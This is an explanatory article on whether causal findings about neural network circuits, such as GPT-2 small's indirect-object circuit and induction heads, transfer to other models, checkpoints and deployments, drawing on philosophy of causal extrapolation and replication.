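# Do causal findings about neural network circuits transfer to other models and checkpoints?

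## What is a circuit finding, and where might it be expected to hold?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by taking its internal computation apart. Much of the work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. A typical study picks one network and one narrow behaviour, then experiments to find the internal parts that produce it. These parts and the connections between them are called a circuit. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain that many studies used toy or small models, so the results carry over to large, unexamined models if the same circuits form there. Otherwise, researchers would have to repeat the analysis for every network and every task.

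### Weights, training and the versions of a model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It computes these scores by multiplication and addition, using millions or billions of numbers called weights. Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model holds a list of numbers called an activation. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations at one position, taken layer by layer, as the model's running state for that token.

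Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head's weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on and what it copies from them. After the heads, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the state at each position separately.

A network's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them slightly, over and over, so that the network's predictions come closer to real text. The seed is the number that fixes the random start and often the order of the training text, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides models for studying these differences, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 154 checkpoints of each *Pythia* model,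 beginning with the untrained network. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific body of data, for instance to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Deployment means putting the model to use, normally inside other software.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers find out which parts of a network matter for a given behaviour by interfering with the network while it runs, because having all the weights is not enough to identify those parts.

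Ablation disables a part of the network to test whether the behaviour breaks. The crudest version sets the part's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the part's usual average output. Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes only what varies from prompt to prompt.

Activation patching swaps an activation for one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two landmarks:

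1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.
4. Compare the outputs. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information about which landmark the sentence was about. If nothing changes, that information was somewhere else.

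A researcher then repeats the third and fourth steps for other layers and positions. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model represents the language, and might miss where it represents the landmark.

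The direction of the swap also matters. Patching an activation from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching from the corrupted prompt into the working one tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, and a careless experimenter may wrongly conclude that it plays no role. If the job needs both heads, restoring only one has no effect, even though that head is half of the mechanism.

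### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-studied circuit in a language model. It is an early result on an old model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and a little over 100 million weights. The task is to supply the next word of an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary, the indirect object.

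Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, which is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the raw score that the network computes for a token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

They then worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching in which the swapped activation can affect only one chosen downstream part of the model. The replacement activations came from the same sentence templates filled with three unrelated names, which removes the information needed to pick out Mary. Patching any one of three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero), caused a large fall in the logit difference. These heads, which the researchers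 called name movers, attend mostly to Mary's name and copy it towards the output. To check the copying, the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For these three heads, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Next they looked for what controls the name movers' attention, and found four heads that direct it away from John. Those four depend on earlier heads that respond when John's name is repeated. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, which is 18% of the model's 144 heads, or 1.1% if one counts each head separately at each token position. The circuit's algorithm is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

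Ablation results call for caution because, when the heads that do a job are removed, others that do not normally do it can take over. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They added eight of the backup heads that took over to the circuit.

### Faithfulness

To measure how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for, researchers ablate everything outside it and score what remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, define faithfulness as a ratio:

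faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

The fully ablated score is the score with every component ablated. For example, if the circuit alone scores 3.4, the fully ablated model 0 and the full model 4.0, faithfulness is (3.4 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 0.85. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Subtracting the fully ablated score removes the part of the circuit's score that would be there with no circuit at all. If the fully ablated model scored 1.0 instead, the same circuit's faithfulness would be 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80.

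Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the gap between the full model's score and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score of 3.56, leaving the often-quoted 87%. That percentage equals the ratio above when the fully ablated score is zero. The circuit alone makes Mary about 22 times as probable as John, compared with 35 times for the full model.

Papers also define faithfulness in other ways. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses a similar ratio, with the model's performance on corrupted inputs as the floor, and sets 85% as the target for a faithful circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the term for a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, where zero is the best possible value. A faithfulness of 0.1 may therefore be quite good when measured as a divergence, though it would be poor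 as a ratio.

Even with a fixed definition of faithfulness, a circuit's score depends on how the ablation is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit under several ablation methods. When they ablated individual connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies, instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured Mary more strongly than the full network did. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average included many prompts on which the circuit and the model disagreed. The type of ablation even changes the task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the parts that supply it, whereas mean ablation preserves that information. Comparisons of a circuit's scores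 across models have to hold the details of the ablation constant, because otherwise a difference may come from the method.

### One experiment, claims of different breadth

Even if Wang and colleagues' experiments are sound, a writer could report them as at least three different claims: "head 9 in layer 9 does this", "some head in the later layers does this", or "models solve the task by this algorithm". Each claim would hold for a different range of models and checkpoints.

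The claim about head 9 names a specific location. It is the easiest claim to check in GPT-2 small, because a researcher knows exactly what to ablate, but it has almost no chance of holding in a separately trained model. The numbering of heads is arbitrary because an attention layer adds up their outputs. Swapping all the weights of head 9 with those of head 3 would leave the network's computation unchanged, so nothing in training favors head 9 over the layer's other heads for moving names.

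"Some head in the later layers" describes a role, and a head in a different position could play the same role in another model. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output. But not all of these heads attended to the two names, which suggested that their behavior was more complicated than that of the name movers in the small model. This is weak evidence that the role recurs, and it comes from a closely related model.

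The claim about the algorithm is the broadest. It could be true where the role claim fails, because different parts can carry out the same steps. GPT-2 small, for example, detects the repeated name with two different kinds of head. The claim also has testable consequences for behaviour. If the model discards repeated names, repeating Mary's name should cause errors, and Wang and colleagues found that it did in 23% of cases. But the experiments examined only one network closely, so they cannot by themselves show that other models use the same algorithm.

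A faithfulness score alone does not establish which algorithm a network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. The 87% figure measures behavioural faithfulness. The evidence for the intermediate steps comes from the path patching and the copying tests, and it is uneven, since Wang and colleagues say they do not understand several components, including the MLPs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense researchers already have every low-level causal fact about a network, because they have its weights, and that the open question is which simpler algorithm describes it faithfully. Deciding whether two networks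 share that algorithm requires separate criteria.

### Four kinds of target

The source of a finding is the model and setting in which researchers made it. The target is wherever somebody wants to apply it.

A **separately trained model** has different weights throughout. In the mildest case, only the random seed used in training differs, as among the *PolyPythias* runs of one size. The Pythia models of different sizes read the same data in the same order but have different numbers of layers and heads. GPT-2 small differs from a recent model in almost every way, including what it can do. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 small scored 92% on indirect objects and zero on addition, and they warn that it may rely on different kinds of mechanism from larger models. Circuit research has since moved to larger, more recent models and to smaller components. In *Language Model Circuits Are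 Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced subject-verb agreement in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to about 200 neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs. This result raises the same question of where else it holds.

A **later checkpoint or a fine-tuned version** has the same architecture as the original model and is trained from its weights. "Head 9.9" still identifies a particular head, so a researcher can directly test even the narrowest claim. The further training may be a few more steps on the same text or a long run for a new purpose. Either could change what the head does or shift its function to a different head.

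When the **same weights are run on new inputs**, only the network's activations change. A finding still might not hold, because the experiments defined the circuit on particular sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results describe behaviour only on the prompts that the researcher used. Arora and colleagues define a circuit so that both its parts and its connections may depend on the input.

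The last target is the **same weights inside a different system**. The software around a deployed model, called its harness, may supply instructions, stored memory, web search or the ability to run code. Each run of the network still produces one token from the weights and the text it is given, so the harness affects the network only by changing that text, as in the case of new inputs. But people who ask about a deployed system usually care about what it gets done over thousands of runs. A tool in that system can supply a step that the network cannot perform alone, and a filter can block an output that the network readily produces. This matters especially for findings that a model can or cannot do something dangerous, which may not hold for the whole system.

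In practice, these changes occur together. Someone who cites the indirect-object circuit in an argument about a current chatbot assumes that the finding holds in a much larger, fine-tuned model from a different training run, on prompts that look nothing like the 15 templates, and in a harness that GPT-2 small did not have.

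## How does replication across models differ from causal generalisation?

Someone could justify applying the indirect-object finding to a current chatbot in two ways. They could point to many other models in which researchers have found the same circuit, which is inductive replication. Or they could explain what made the circuit form in GPT-2 small and show that the same cause was present in the chatbot's training, which is causal generalisation. This pair of labels is not standard in philosophy, but several philosophers draw much the same distinction in other terms.

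### Two arguments for one claim

The difference is easier to see in a simpler circuit, the induction circuit, which helps a model continue a sequence that has already occurred in the same text. If "Marta Kowalski" appears once and "Marta" appears again later, the circuit raises the score of "Kowalski". *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes the circuit as a pair of attention heads. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Kowalski" includes a record of "Marta". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Marta" attends to that position and copies its token, "Kowalski".

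Suppose that nobody has analysed a certain language model, M, and that the claim at issue is that M contains an induction circuit. The argument from replication is:

1. Researchers examined ten language models and found an induction circuit in each.
2. The ten are a fair sample of some population of models.
3. M belongs to that population.
4. Therefore, M probably contains an induction circuit.

The argument from causes is:

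1. In one closely studied model, training on next-token prediction caused an induction circuit to form, because text is full of repeated sequences and the circuit makes them easier to predict.
2. This cause needs helping factors, among them at least two layers of attention and enough training.
3. M had the same training task and the same helping factors.
4. Nothing in M prevented the circuit from forming.
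5. The same cause, with the same helping factors and nothing in its way, has the same effect in M as in the model studied.
6. Therefore, M contains an induction circuit.

The circuit needs two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, and heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output.

A count of ten agreements gives the same probability for M as for every other member of the population. An unusual architecture doesn't change that probability unless it casts doubt on whether M belongs to the population. The causal argument implies that M has the circuit if the cause and its helping factors were present, and that M cannot have it with only one layer of attention. This prediction can extend to a model unlike any that researchers have examined, if someone can check the factors. If the developer keeps the training details secret, outsiders cannot check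 them and so cannot use the causal argument to predict whether M has the circuit.

Suppose an eleventh model turns out to have no induction circuit. The claim that all models have one is then false, and the claim that most do is a little weaker, but the count doesn't help predict where the next exception will occur. A researcher with a causal account would look for a missing factor. If the eleventh model has a single attention layer, the exception is what the account predicted and supports it. If every listed factor was present, the account is wrong or the list is incomplete. Any model has some peculiarity that a researcher could call a missing factor after the fact, so the account remains testable only if researchers write down the factors before looking or test the newly proposed factor in other models.

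In practice, the causal argument is weakest at its opening premise. Trott notes that keeping track of earlier sequences is an intuitive solution to the problem of predicting text, which ties the circuit to the training objective. But a circuit's usefulness does not show that training produced it for that reason, and many useful circuits may never form. Most published work does not supply the missing evidence. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single checkpoint, and neglects the ultimate cause of the structures it finds.

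### What ten agreements are worth

Let p be the share of models in the population that lack the circuit. If the ten models are independent draws, the chance that all ten have it is (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

This does not mean that a quarter of models are exceptions. It means that ten agreements in a row cannot rule out, at the usual standard of confidence, an exception rate as high as 26%. The same formula gives the bound for other numbers of cases:

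| Independent cases, no exceptions | 95% upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One exception in eleven cases would raise the bound from 26% to about 36%.

The ten models might come from two families of five, with the members of each family sharing their training data and most of their design. Whatever made the circuit form in one member was then probably present in the other four, so their agreement adds little evidence. If each family counts as a single case, the bound is 78%. The appropriate bound could lie anywhere between this and the figure for ten independent models. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models, m the number per family, and ρ the correlation between members of a family. With ρ at 0.5, ten models count as about 3.3 independent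 cases, and the bound is roughly 59%. But ρ can't be estimated from these ten models, because they all have the circuit, so researchers have to make a causal judgement about how far shared data and design make models alike.

A Bayesian calculation does not avoid this difficulty, because its starting assumption needs a justification. If we assume that every exception rate is equally likely beforehand, ten independent agreements give M an 11 in 12 chance of having the circuit, and two give it a 3 in 4 chance. Reiss (2019), in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, imagines discovering a black bird of an unknown kind. The prior probability that all birds of that kind are black could be a half, because a bird is either black or not, or a sixth, because one theory of vision has six main colours. Theorems show that different priors lead to similar conclusions as evidence accumulates, but Reiss points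 out that these theorems assume independent evidence, and repeated observations tend to come from similar circumstances.

Independence also depends on the population. Ten training runs that differ only in their seed are a good sample of the runs that one recipe can produce, but they amount to one case as a sample of language models in general, because they share the same data, architecture and training code. Trott's case study uses different seeds of four small Pythia models, which he calls arguably the simplest possible population. He defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what a representative sample of such instances would be. There is no agreed answer. He adds that existing models are a poor sample of the models that could exist, because companies and research groups built them for particular purposes. Researchers also have no list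 of language models to sample from, as pollsters have of voters, and the population that matters to a safety researcher may consist largely of models that nobody has built yet.

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that a successful replication tests only for sources of error that differ between the two experiments. When laboratories around the world confirmed that patients with gastritis carried a particular stomach bacterium, they ruled out the possibility that the finding was due to some peculiarity of the first laboratory. But if ten circuit studies all use the same ablation method, and the method itself creates the appearance of a circuit, all ten will report the same false result.

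### Capacities, invariance and dispositions

The closest match to the distinction between the two arguments comes from debates about medicine. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people at random to a treatment or a comparison group, so a difference in outcomes must come from the treatment. In *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2011) points out that such a trial shows only that the treatment works somewhere, whereas a doctor or a government needs to know that it will work for them. One way to infer the second from the first is simple enumerative induction, as when someone sees a series of white swans and expects the next to be white. This requires many varied cases, a reason to think that the property carries over, and some idea of how far. One good experiment on electrons is enough for electric charge, but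 Cartwright thinks that most causal relations come with no comparable guarantee that the result will carry over.

Cartwright's alternative is knowledge of capacities. A treatment has a capacity if it reliably promotes an outcome across a range of circumstances, even if its effect varies in size with what else is present. Magnets attract metal objects almost everywhere. The Heimlich manoeuvre clears a blocked airway in almost anyone, because it relies on bodily structures that nearly everyone shares. Someone who knows this does not need the next patient to resemble earlier ones in other respects, but the helping factors must be present and no countervailing cause can be too strong. She acknowledges that a handful of trials cannot establish a capacity. Doing so, she says, generally requires understanding why the treatment can produce the outcome, and there is no explicit method for showing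 that one has this understanding.

Activation patching is in one respect better than any medical trial, because researchers can run the identical network twice with a single difference between the runs. This makes for strong causal claims about the network they used. It does nothing for claims about other networks. In *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case* (Cartwright, 2022), Cartwright warns against the thought that a result must be general because it is causal. She writes the effect of a treatment on an individual i as

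O(i) = α(i)T(i) + W(i)

where O is the outcome, T the treatment, W the causes that act separately from the treatment, and α the helping factors that determine how much difference the treatment makes. An ideal trial measures the average of α among its participants. A new population will show the same average effect only if its average α is the same, and the trial provides no information about that. In the induction example, T is the training pressure from repeated text, O the strength of the resulting circuit, and α is zero for any model with one layer of attention. However carefully a researcher measures the effect in a deep model, the result will be useless for a shallow one unless she also knows what α depends on.

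A single case can still provide good evidence about what caused an outcome in that case. *Single Case Causes* (Cartwright, 2015) gives the example of someone who swallows poison, takes an emetic and survives. She could credit the emetic without a comparison group because she took it in time, she vomited, the vomit contained much of the poison, and few people survive the poison unaided. Similar evidence is available for a network. If a previous-token head appeared in training shortly before the induction head, and the model's predictions on repeated text improved just as the induction head formed, this would support the proposed cause in that one model. To apply a causal conclusion to other cases, Cartwright relies on the system that gives rise to the causal principle. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from Newton's theory and the structure of the solar system, so an astronomer knows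 what kind of system they should hold in.

James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation offers a more experimental way to find the range of a causal claim. An intervention on a factor is a change that can affect the outcome only through that factor. A relation is invariant if it continues to hold under some range of interventions, wide or narrow. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites Woodward for the point that knowing a mechanism shows how to change or control what it produces. For transfer, it matters which interventions the researcher made. Swapping activations inside a trained network shows how its output depends on a head. To learn how the existence of that head depends on the training data, the researcher has to change the data and train again.

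Rani Lill Anjum and Stephen Mumford understand causes as dispositions, or tendencies. They write in their abstract for *Powers, Causation and Probability* that a cause tends towards its effect without guaranteeing it, because other tendencies can counteract it. In *Causation in Scientific Methods*, Anjum objects to the assumption that the same cause should have the same effect everywhere, and finds traces of it in the search for invariance. A lit match, for example, affects a candle and dynamite differently. On this view, exceptions are normal, and a scientist learns more from studying how a cause interacts with its context than from repeating the same set-up. The disagreement with Woodward matters less here than in medicine, because researchers can retrain a small network under altered conditions as often as their budget allows, and the same experiments would show both how widely an effect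 holds and how it depends on context.

Anjum and Mumford also give a reason to distinguish a causal finding from a causal generalisation. In *Powers as Causal Truthmakers* (2014), they quote Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that if A came from B, it does not follow that every similar B produces a similar A. If every similar B does produce a similar A, that is an additional fact.

### Does the causal argument still need induction?

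One objection to the causal argument is that it also relies on induction. Anyone who makes it must assume that the same cause will have the same effect in M, a model nobody has examined. They must also assume that M resembles the studied model in every respect that matters, although researchers can compare only the respects they have thought of. Gorard and Tan, in *Reviewing the logic of social scientific claims*, argue that causal claims need more assumptions than general descriptive ones, which suggests that the causal route is the riskier of the two. In The Philosophers' Magazine's interview *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, even Cartwright describes the reach of a physical law as a matter of "how big an induction you want to make".

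One reply appeals to the nature of causal powers. Cartwright and Pemberton (2011) hold that what a power does when exercised is part of its nature, so a different characteristic effect implies a different power. If so, the same power acts in the same way by definition, but it remains uncertain whether a given model's training has that power. If M trains on repetitive text and forms no induction circuit, with nothing to prevent it, we will conclude that M's training lacked the power, which nobody could have known in advance. *Necessary connections and the problem of induction* (2011) examines the wider hope that necessary connections in nature would remove the worry about induction, and cautions against it.

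In *Induction Reconfigured*, the philosopher Colin McGinn writes that the idea that things have natures which explain their behaviour "is not an inference from some to all". He treats it as a hypothesis about how the world works, which people accept because the alternative is a giant coincidence. He comes close to calling causal generalisation non-inductive, although he concedes that the hypothesis is open to sceptical doubt. The hypothesis is also too general to settle anything about M, because it is compatible with almost any view about which models form which circuits.

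The best reply comes from Norton, who denies that induction rests on any universal rule, whether about counting cases or about causes. In his view, an inductive inference is justified by facts about its subject matter. Reiss illustrates the idea with electrons and gold coins. Physicists can measure the mass of one electron and infer the mass of all, because particles of a kind share their intrinsic properties. They can't do the same with a gold coin, because mints make coins of many weights. The two inferences have the same form, but the facts about electrons and coins make the first good and the second bad. Norton argues in *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2024) that centuries of attempts to state a general causal principle with factual content have failed. The causal argument about M therefore needs a narrower premise than "like causes act alike", for example that transformers with at least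 two attention layers form induction circuits when they train for long enough on repetitive text.

That narrower premise is itself a generalisation and needs evidence from more than one model. The argument is therefore "non-inductive" only in the sense that it does not rest on counting cases like M. Reiss also objects to Norton that scientists often reason from theories whose truth is still in question, and that calling those theories facts hides the risk. This criticism applies with some force to interpretability. Physicists can use the Standard Model to justify treating electrons as alike, but interpretability researchers have no theory of comparable standing about which networks are alike.

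On Norton's account, an argument from ten agreeing results is only as strong as the reason for thinking that models are more like electrons than like coins, and that reason will usually concern how training produces circuits. The sampling calculation also relied on a causal judgement, because whether to count ten cases or two depended on whether shared training data makes models alike. Causal claims depend on replication too, since researchers need repeated experiments to establish a cause.

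Arguments from replication and from causes are strengthened by different evidence and fail in different ways. Someone who relies on replication should look for another model that shares as little as possible with those already tested. Someone with a causal account should instead remove a factor thought to help the circuit form, retrain, and see whether the circuit fails to form. An argument from replication fails when the sampled models share an unnoticed feature that the target model lacks. A causal argument can fail even with an excellent sample if the target contains an obstacle that nobody anticipated. A claim about a model outside the range of those examined has to rely mainly on causes, because the replications don't cover such models. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends using the formal theory of transportability to work out which facts about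 the target are needed.

### Why not describe one model at a time?

Some would say that interpretability needs neither argument. Trott discusses this objection using the distinction between idiographic research, which describes individual cases, as a biography does, and nomothetic research, which looks for general claims. A few language models have so many users that an accurate account of one would be worth having even if it applied to nothing else, and Cartwright's work on single cases suggests that such an account could still be causal.

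Trott accepts that generalisation is not a problem for interpretability if the field is idiographic, meaning that it aims to explain particular models. He replies that the field has not worked this way, since it has treated universal circuits as a goal from early on. He quotes Chris Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that if circuits mostly failed to recur, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". This shows that generality would be convenient and that prominent researchers wanted it, but not that circuits are general. Olah and colleagues also allowed for a middle position in which some lessons transfer and others do not.

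The case for describing models one at a time would be stronger if software could quickly find the circuits in any new model, because researchers could then analyse each one as it appeared. Trott answers that they would still need concepts for describing how the models resemble and differ from one another, and that the ability to predict such differences would be a measure of the field's progress. Generalisation would also still matter for two practical reasons that Trott does not give. Automated analysis requires a model's weights, which many developers do not release, so outsiders would still have to reason from models they can inspect. It also can't begin until a model exists, so it can't help anyone decide whether to train that model.

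*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes pragmatic interpretability, another approach that sets the question aside. Its proponents try to improve measurable proxies instead of explaining behaviour through a model's internals. But a method that scores well on a proxy in one model may not score well in another, so someone will still have to decide whether to trust it in a new model without retesting it.

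Even researchers who only want to describe a single model have to generalise from the prompts they tested to untested ones.

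## What must be known about a second model to apply a finding to it untested?

The causal argument for transfer relies on facts about the target model, such as how many attention layers it has and whether anything stopped the circuit from forming. If establishing those facts takes as much work as analysing the model from scratch, the earlier finding saves no effort.

### The extrapolator's circle

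The philosopher Daniel Steel named this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on how biologists and social scientists apply causal findings from one population to another. In a review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott asks what justifies applying a finding to a target nobody has checked, and what the original study was for if somebody has checked it. Critics of animal experiments press the second question. They argue that to show a rat is a good stand-in for a human, a toxicologist would have to know how the substance acts in humans, and then wouldn't need the rat.

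Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, supposes that X causes Y in population A through an intermediate step Z, and asks whether X also causes Y in population B. It would help to learn that B has the same mechanism, but anyone who learns that X affects Z and Z affects Y in B can already answer the question without the experiment in A. Similarly, a researcher could show that an unanalysed model uses the indirect-object circuit by finding each class of head in it, but she would then have already done the circuit analysis on that model.

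One way to avoid the circle is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott objects that under this rule, the less we know about two systems, the more freely we may extrapolate, because we can name fewer differences between them. The rule also gives no guidance once a difference turns up. Steel requires an account of extrapolation to work even when source and target differ in ways that matter, since they nearly always do.

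Trott thinks that many of the methodological problems in research on language models are really about the limits of extrapolation. His example is cognitive scientists' use of language models as "model organisms" for human thought, much as toxicologists use rats, and he finds little discussion of which inferences this permits. Researchers who extrapolate to another language model rather than to people have one advantage, which is that they can inspect and alter every part of the target if they have its weights.

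### Comparative process tracing

Steel's remedy starts from the thought that partial knowledge of the target may be enough if it concerns the right stage of the process. He calls the method comparative process tracing. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper that proposes it for animal research, argues that earlier accounts based on capacities or on mechanisms did not explain how to extrapolate despite relevant differences and with limited information about the target. The method has four steps:

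1. Trace the mechanism in the source, stage by stage, from cause to outcome.
2. Work out at which stages the target is likely to differ in a way that would change the result.
3. Look for a downstream bottleneck, a stage close to the outcome through which every effect of the cause must pass.
4. Compare source and target at that stage. If changing the cause changes the bottleneck in the target too, then either the earlier stages are alike or their differences do not block the effect.

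Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that food-spoiling moulds produce. It caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, a leading cause of the same disease. A randomised trial would have been unethical, so researchers had to ask whether humans are more like rats or mice.

Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three, but faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxify the product very effectively, but rats and humans do not. In rat liver cells the product binds to DNA, and the affected cells have unusually many mutations of one kind. The researchers found the same kind of mutation in human cells in the laboratory, and concluded that the rat was the better model for humans. They did not need to follow the whole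 process in a living person, because damage to the DNA showed that the earlier stages had not neutralised the poison.

The comparison also gave a rough idea of the size of the effect. Human cells had more of the poison bound to their DNA than rat cells did, which suggests that the effect is at least as large in humans as in rats. Trott cautions that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, so the setting may explain part of the difference.

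Steel also offers a theorem, which Russo (2009) sets out in *Comparative process tracing*. Suppose that X promotes Y in the source and that the routes from X to Y do not have opposing effects on Y. Then X promotes Y in the target population if at least some of its members have the mechanism with nothing blocking it. The theorem gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

### Tracing a circuit in a second model

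In the indirect-object circuit, repeating John's name turns the name movers' attention away from him. A researcher who has the weights of M could test whether repetition has the same effect there by running M on sentences that repeat John's name and on matched sentences with three different names, and recording how strongly the later heads attend to each name. An ordinary run of the model gives these attention values, so she does not have to redo the path patching and search through the components one by one. If the heads that copy names attend less to John when his name is repeated, information about the repetition has reached them, whichever heads carried it.

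This takes much less work than a full analysis, but it depends on the name movers being a bottleneck, and in a transformer they may not be. Each head adds its output to a running state that continues to the end of the network, so an early head can influence the output without going through the name movers. All the effects must pass through the final state at the last position, from which the model computes its scores. But comparing two models there is close to comparing their outputs, and reveals almost nothing about how the models produced them. Comparing them at an earlier stage would reveal more about the mechanism, but effects could bypass that stage more easily.

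The indirect-object circuit also violates the condition in Steel's theorem, because one of its seven classes of heads lowers the score of the correct name. Since some routes raise that score and others lower it, a researcher cannot infer the direction of the total effect from a change at the name movers alone and would have to measure the output as well.

Russo also objects that several different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, so showing that X promotes Y in the target does not show how. A regulator deciding whether to restrict aflatoxin may not need to know the mechanism, but in interpretability the mechanism is often the finding that people want to transfer. A match at the bottleneck would support the claim that repeating a name affects copying in M, but M might detect the repetition by quite different steps.

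The economist and philosopher Francesco Guala had earlier described extrapolation as reasoning by analogy between an experiment and its target. Steel objected that this account did not say precisely enough where to compare the experiment with the target. In *Extrapolation, analogy and comparative process tracing*, Guala (2010) accepts that Steel's method is more detailed, but argues that their approaches are similar in spirit and that some extrapolations may not need process tracing. According to Russo, Steel conceded that his method is a form of analogical reasoning.

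Van Eersel, Koppenol-Gonzalez and Reiss (2019), in *Extrapolation of Experimental Results through Analogical Reasoning from Latent Classes*, recount Guala's example of the auctions of leases on the US outer continental shelf, where winning bids were systematically too high. One explanation was the "winner's curse", in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. In a laboratory auction, bids fell when the experimenters gave participants public information about the value. In the real auctions, leases were more profitable on tracts with more public information. Public information had matching effects in both settings, so it was reasonable to apply the laboratory explanation to the real auctions.

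This kind of comparison needs only inputs and outputs, so a researcher can make it with a model whose weights are secret. For instance, she could repeat Mary's name and see whether M makes the mistake that GPT-2 small sometimes made. But van Eersel and colleagues point out that similar outcomes may have different causes. It would also be hard to interpret M not making the mistake, since a more capable model might use the same algorithm and correct its errors with another process.

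Khosrowi's main objection to comparative process tracing concerns targets in which the cause has never operated. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and fallen ill, and the question was whether to attribute the illness to it. Policymakers more often want to predict what an untried measure will do. Suppose that free bed nets reduce malaria in one region because people hang them over their beds. In another region, people might use them as fishing nets. Before anyone distributes nets there, nobody has one hung over a bed, so observational data cannot show whether the mechanism is the same. Distributing some nets would show this, but it would also measure the effect directly, which would make extrapolating from the first region unnecessary.

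This objection is much weaker for a researcher who has M's weights, because she can intervene on M whenever she likes, and a few tests at one stage take far less work than a complete analysis. It applies fully when M does not exist yet, for example when a developer is deciding whether to train it. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking residents how they would use the nets. A developer could similarly train a small model on M's planned data and look for the circuit there. This would test whether the data can produce the circuit, but not whether it does so at M's full size.

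### Reweighting a measured effect

Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ. They may contain different proportions of the cases in which an effect is large or small. The same factor may change the effect by a different amount in each population. The causal pathways may also differ, so that X can affect Y in one population but not in the other. Running the same weights on new prompts can change only the proportions of different prompts, while a model with new weights may differ at all three levels.

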